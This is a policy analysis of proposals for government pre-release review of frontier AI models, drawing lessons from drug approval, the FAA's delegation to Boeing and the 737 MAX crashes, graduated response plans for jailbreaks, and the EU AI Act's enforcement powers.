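Testing an AI model also differs from a drug trial because some people will try to make the model harmful. If 3 patients in 3,000 have a bad reaction to a drug, a doctor has some idea of the risk to the next patient, but after 3,000 failed attempts to jailbreak a model, the next attacker may still find a method that works and post it online for others to use. An agency could therefore approve a model on good evidence and have to review it again a week later.

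### Private auditors, and what happened at Boeing

Licensed private auditors, which the FRONTIER Act would require for the largest companies, might avoid some of the delays and politics of a federal regulator. Sexton notes the argument that private firms may be better at balancing safety with bringing products to market, and that a decision made outside the government is harder for the White House to control.

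Private auditors may be lenient with the clients who pay them, and Sexton points out that a private firm will also find it harder to get classified information. The FRONTIER Act also would not provide the independence from politics that supporters want, because the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to stop a model.

CAISI has ties to industry too. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. The article favors a research body outside both the industry and the intelligence agencies that would also examine issues such as privacy.

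Aviation shows the risk of having a company's employees do a regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new airliners meet safety rules, but it has never had enough staff to check every part itself. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization program, Boeing chose employees to examine its designs and approve many of them on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a little over 40.

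Boeing's new 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Bad readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not regain control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's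 work. It still thought delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely enough involved.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, was harsher. Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, but it did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so more experts would not have solved the whole problem.

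Congress kept the delegation program but tightened it in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

- The FAA has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies may not interfere with their work.
- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA has to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new design feature.
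- The act authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other specialists.

The law helped somewhat. An expert panel it created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would work for separate companies, so a developer's managers could not set their salaries, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. The MCAS case also applies closely to AI models, because developers keep changing them. An auditor might test a model in a closed environment and never learn that the company later gave it access to the internet. A license would need a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new test, and the government would need staff who could tell whether an auditor had missed something.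 Private auditing therefore doesn't remove the need for a well-funded CAISI, which Sexton wants under either approach.

The FAA nevertheless has advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It can compare a new airliner with detailed design standards and decades of flight records. After a crash, investigators can usually recover wreckage and flight data, but the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model helped the attacker. The FAA can also ground an unsafe plane until the manufacturer repairs it, which nobody can do with copies of a model's weights. MCAS was a malfunction, so its history is more relevant to models that escape control than to people who deliberately misuse them.

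### No power to hold back a release

Some critics oppose giving the government any power to delay a model. Loesel imagines one administration asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and a later one asking a developer to explain why its model's output contradicts federal policy. Londoño (2026) makes a similar argument for the Cato Institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* and adds that officials have more reason to retaliate against a product that can produce political speech than against most others.

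Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for spreading power beyond the executive branch, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the administration's use of federal infrastructure money to pressure states with AI laws.

Companies can also use a review to their advantage. Just Security argues that the largest developers may prefer a system that relies on officials' discretion because they, unlike their smaller competitors, have the access to influence it. It predicts that making the June order's process mandatory would entrench them further. An OpenAI executive told Politico in June that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. That plan could reflect concern about safety, a wish to keep out competitors, or both.

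These arguments are a strong case against giving officials a vague new power, but they do not cover the power officials already have. The Commerce Department shut down two models without a new regulator, and if Congress does nothing, the department can try again. Sexton says a standing government veto over releases is "already the status quo". To remove that power, Congress would have to limit export controls by law.

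Londoño largely accepts this. He considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI but thinks the White House's informal system may be worse. An agency that works under a statute has to give technical reasons for its decisions, and companies can appeal them. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to negotiate in private over a claim that another company had made. Londoño wants Congress to create a narrow process that covers only significant risks and clearly limits officials' power. He would therefore still give the government some authority, which puts him closer to Sexton than their starting points would suggest.

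### Steps between inaction and shutdown

Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, has the most detailed plan for limiting the power. Under it, Congress would make CAISI an independent agency that reviews models for up to 30 days before release and matches its response to the danger. The first two columns of the table show the plan's four steps, and the last shows what each would require in practice.

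| Finding | Response | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | Testers who can reproduce the jailbreak, time for the developer to fix it, and a retest |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditional release, narrower access and more logging | A measure of how much the model helps, a way to check customers, and rules on who can read the logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix | Legal authority to restrict the model, a written finding, and a test the developer has to pass to end the restriction |
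| An acute national security threat | An emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies | Testers with clearances and secure computers, a first judgment within 72 hours, and a full written decision within 30 days |

The government would have to prove its case at every step. A restriction would need an independently validated finding and would end if officials missed a deadline. Courts could also review the restriction.

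Rasser argues that the 72-hour limit is realistic, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from the pre-release review. Three days might be enough to find out whether a reported jailbreak works, but it may not be enough to find out what else the same technique can unlock, which seems to have been officials' fear in June.

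For such a case, the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) recommends the procedure that security researchers use for software flaws. The government would describe the jailbreak to the developer in confidence and allow a fixed period for a patch. The developer would get written notice, a chance to respond and a way to appeal. Fable 5 could then have stayed online while Anthropic built the new classifier.

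That assumes the two sides agree on how serious the problem is. Anthropic thought Amazon's jailbreak belonged on the lowest step, and officials treated it as if it belonged on the highest. A list of possible responses doesn't settle such a dispute, so the outcome depends largely on who chooses among them. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms and restrict their moves to and from industry. Rasser would also have the agency publish unclassified findings and get its money from Congress instead of from company fees. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would review the agency's work, and the agency would close unless Congress renewed it.

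Some of these protections are stronger than others. FTC commissioners have fixed terms too, and Trump dismissed two of them anyway. Published findings would probably be harder to get around, because a company and its customers could compare them with what officials did. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Rasser cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

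The ladder works much less well for open-weight models. After release, the developer cannot check who uses the model or read their logs, and even an emergency order could do little more than stop the developer from distributing more copies. An agency would have to make its most important decision about the model before release, when it knew least about how people would use it.

The European Commission has held powers of this kind over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require fixes, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Because the Commission alone enforces these rules, it also has a lot of influence over how they are interpreted.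 The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the act's definition of a "serious incident" fits frontier models poorly, so the Commission's guidelines extended it to serious cybersecurity breaches. Unlike drug licensing, the system does not require a developer to get approval before launch. But the Commission can fine a developer for refusing to hand over a model for evaluation, while CAISI has no power to penalize a refusal.
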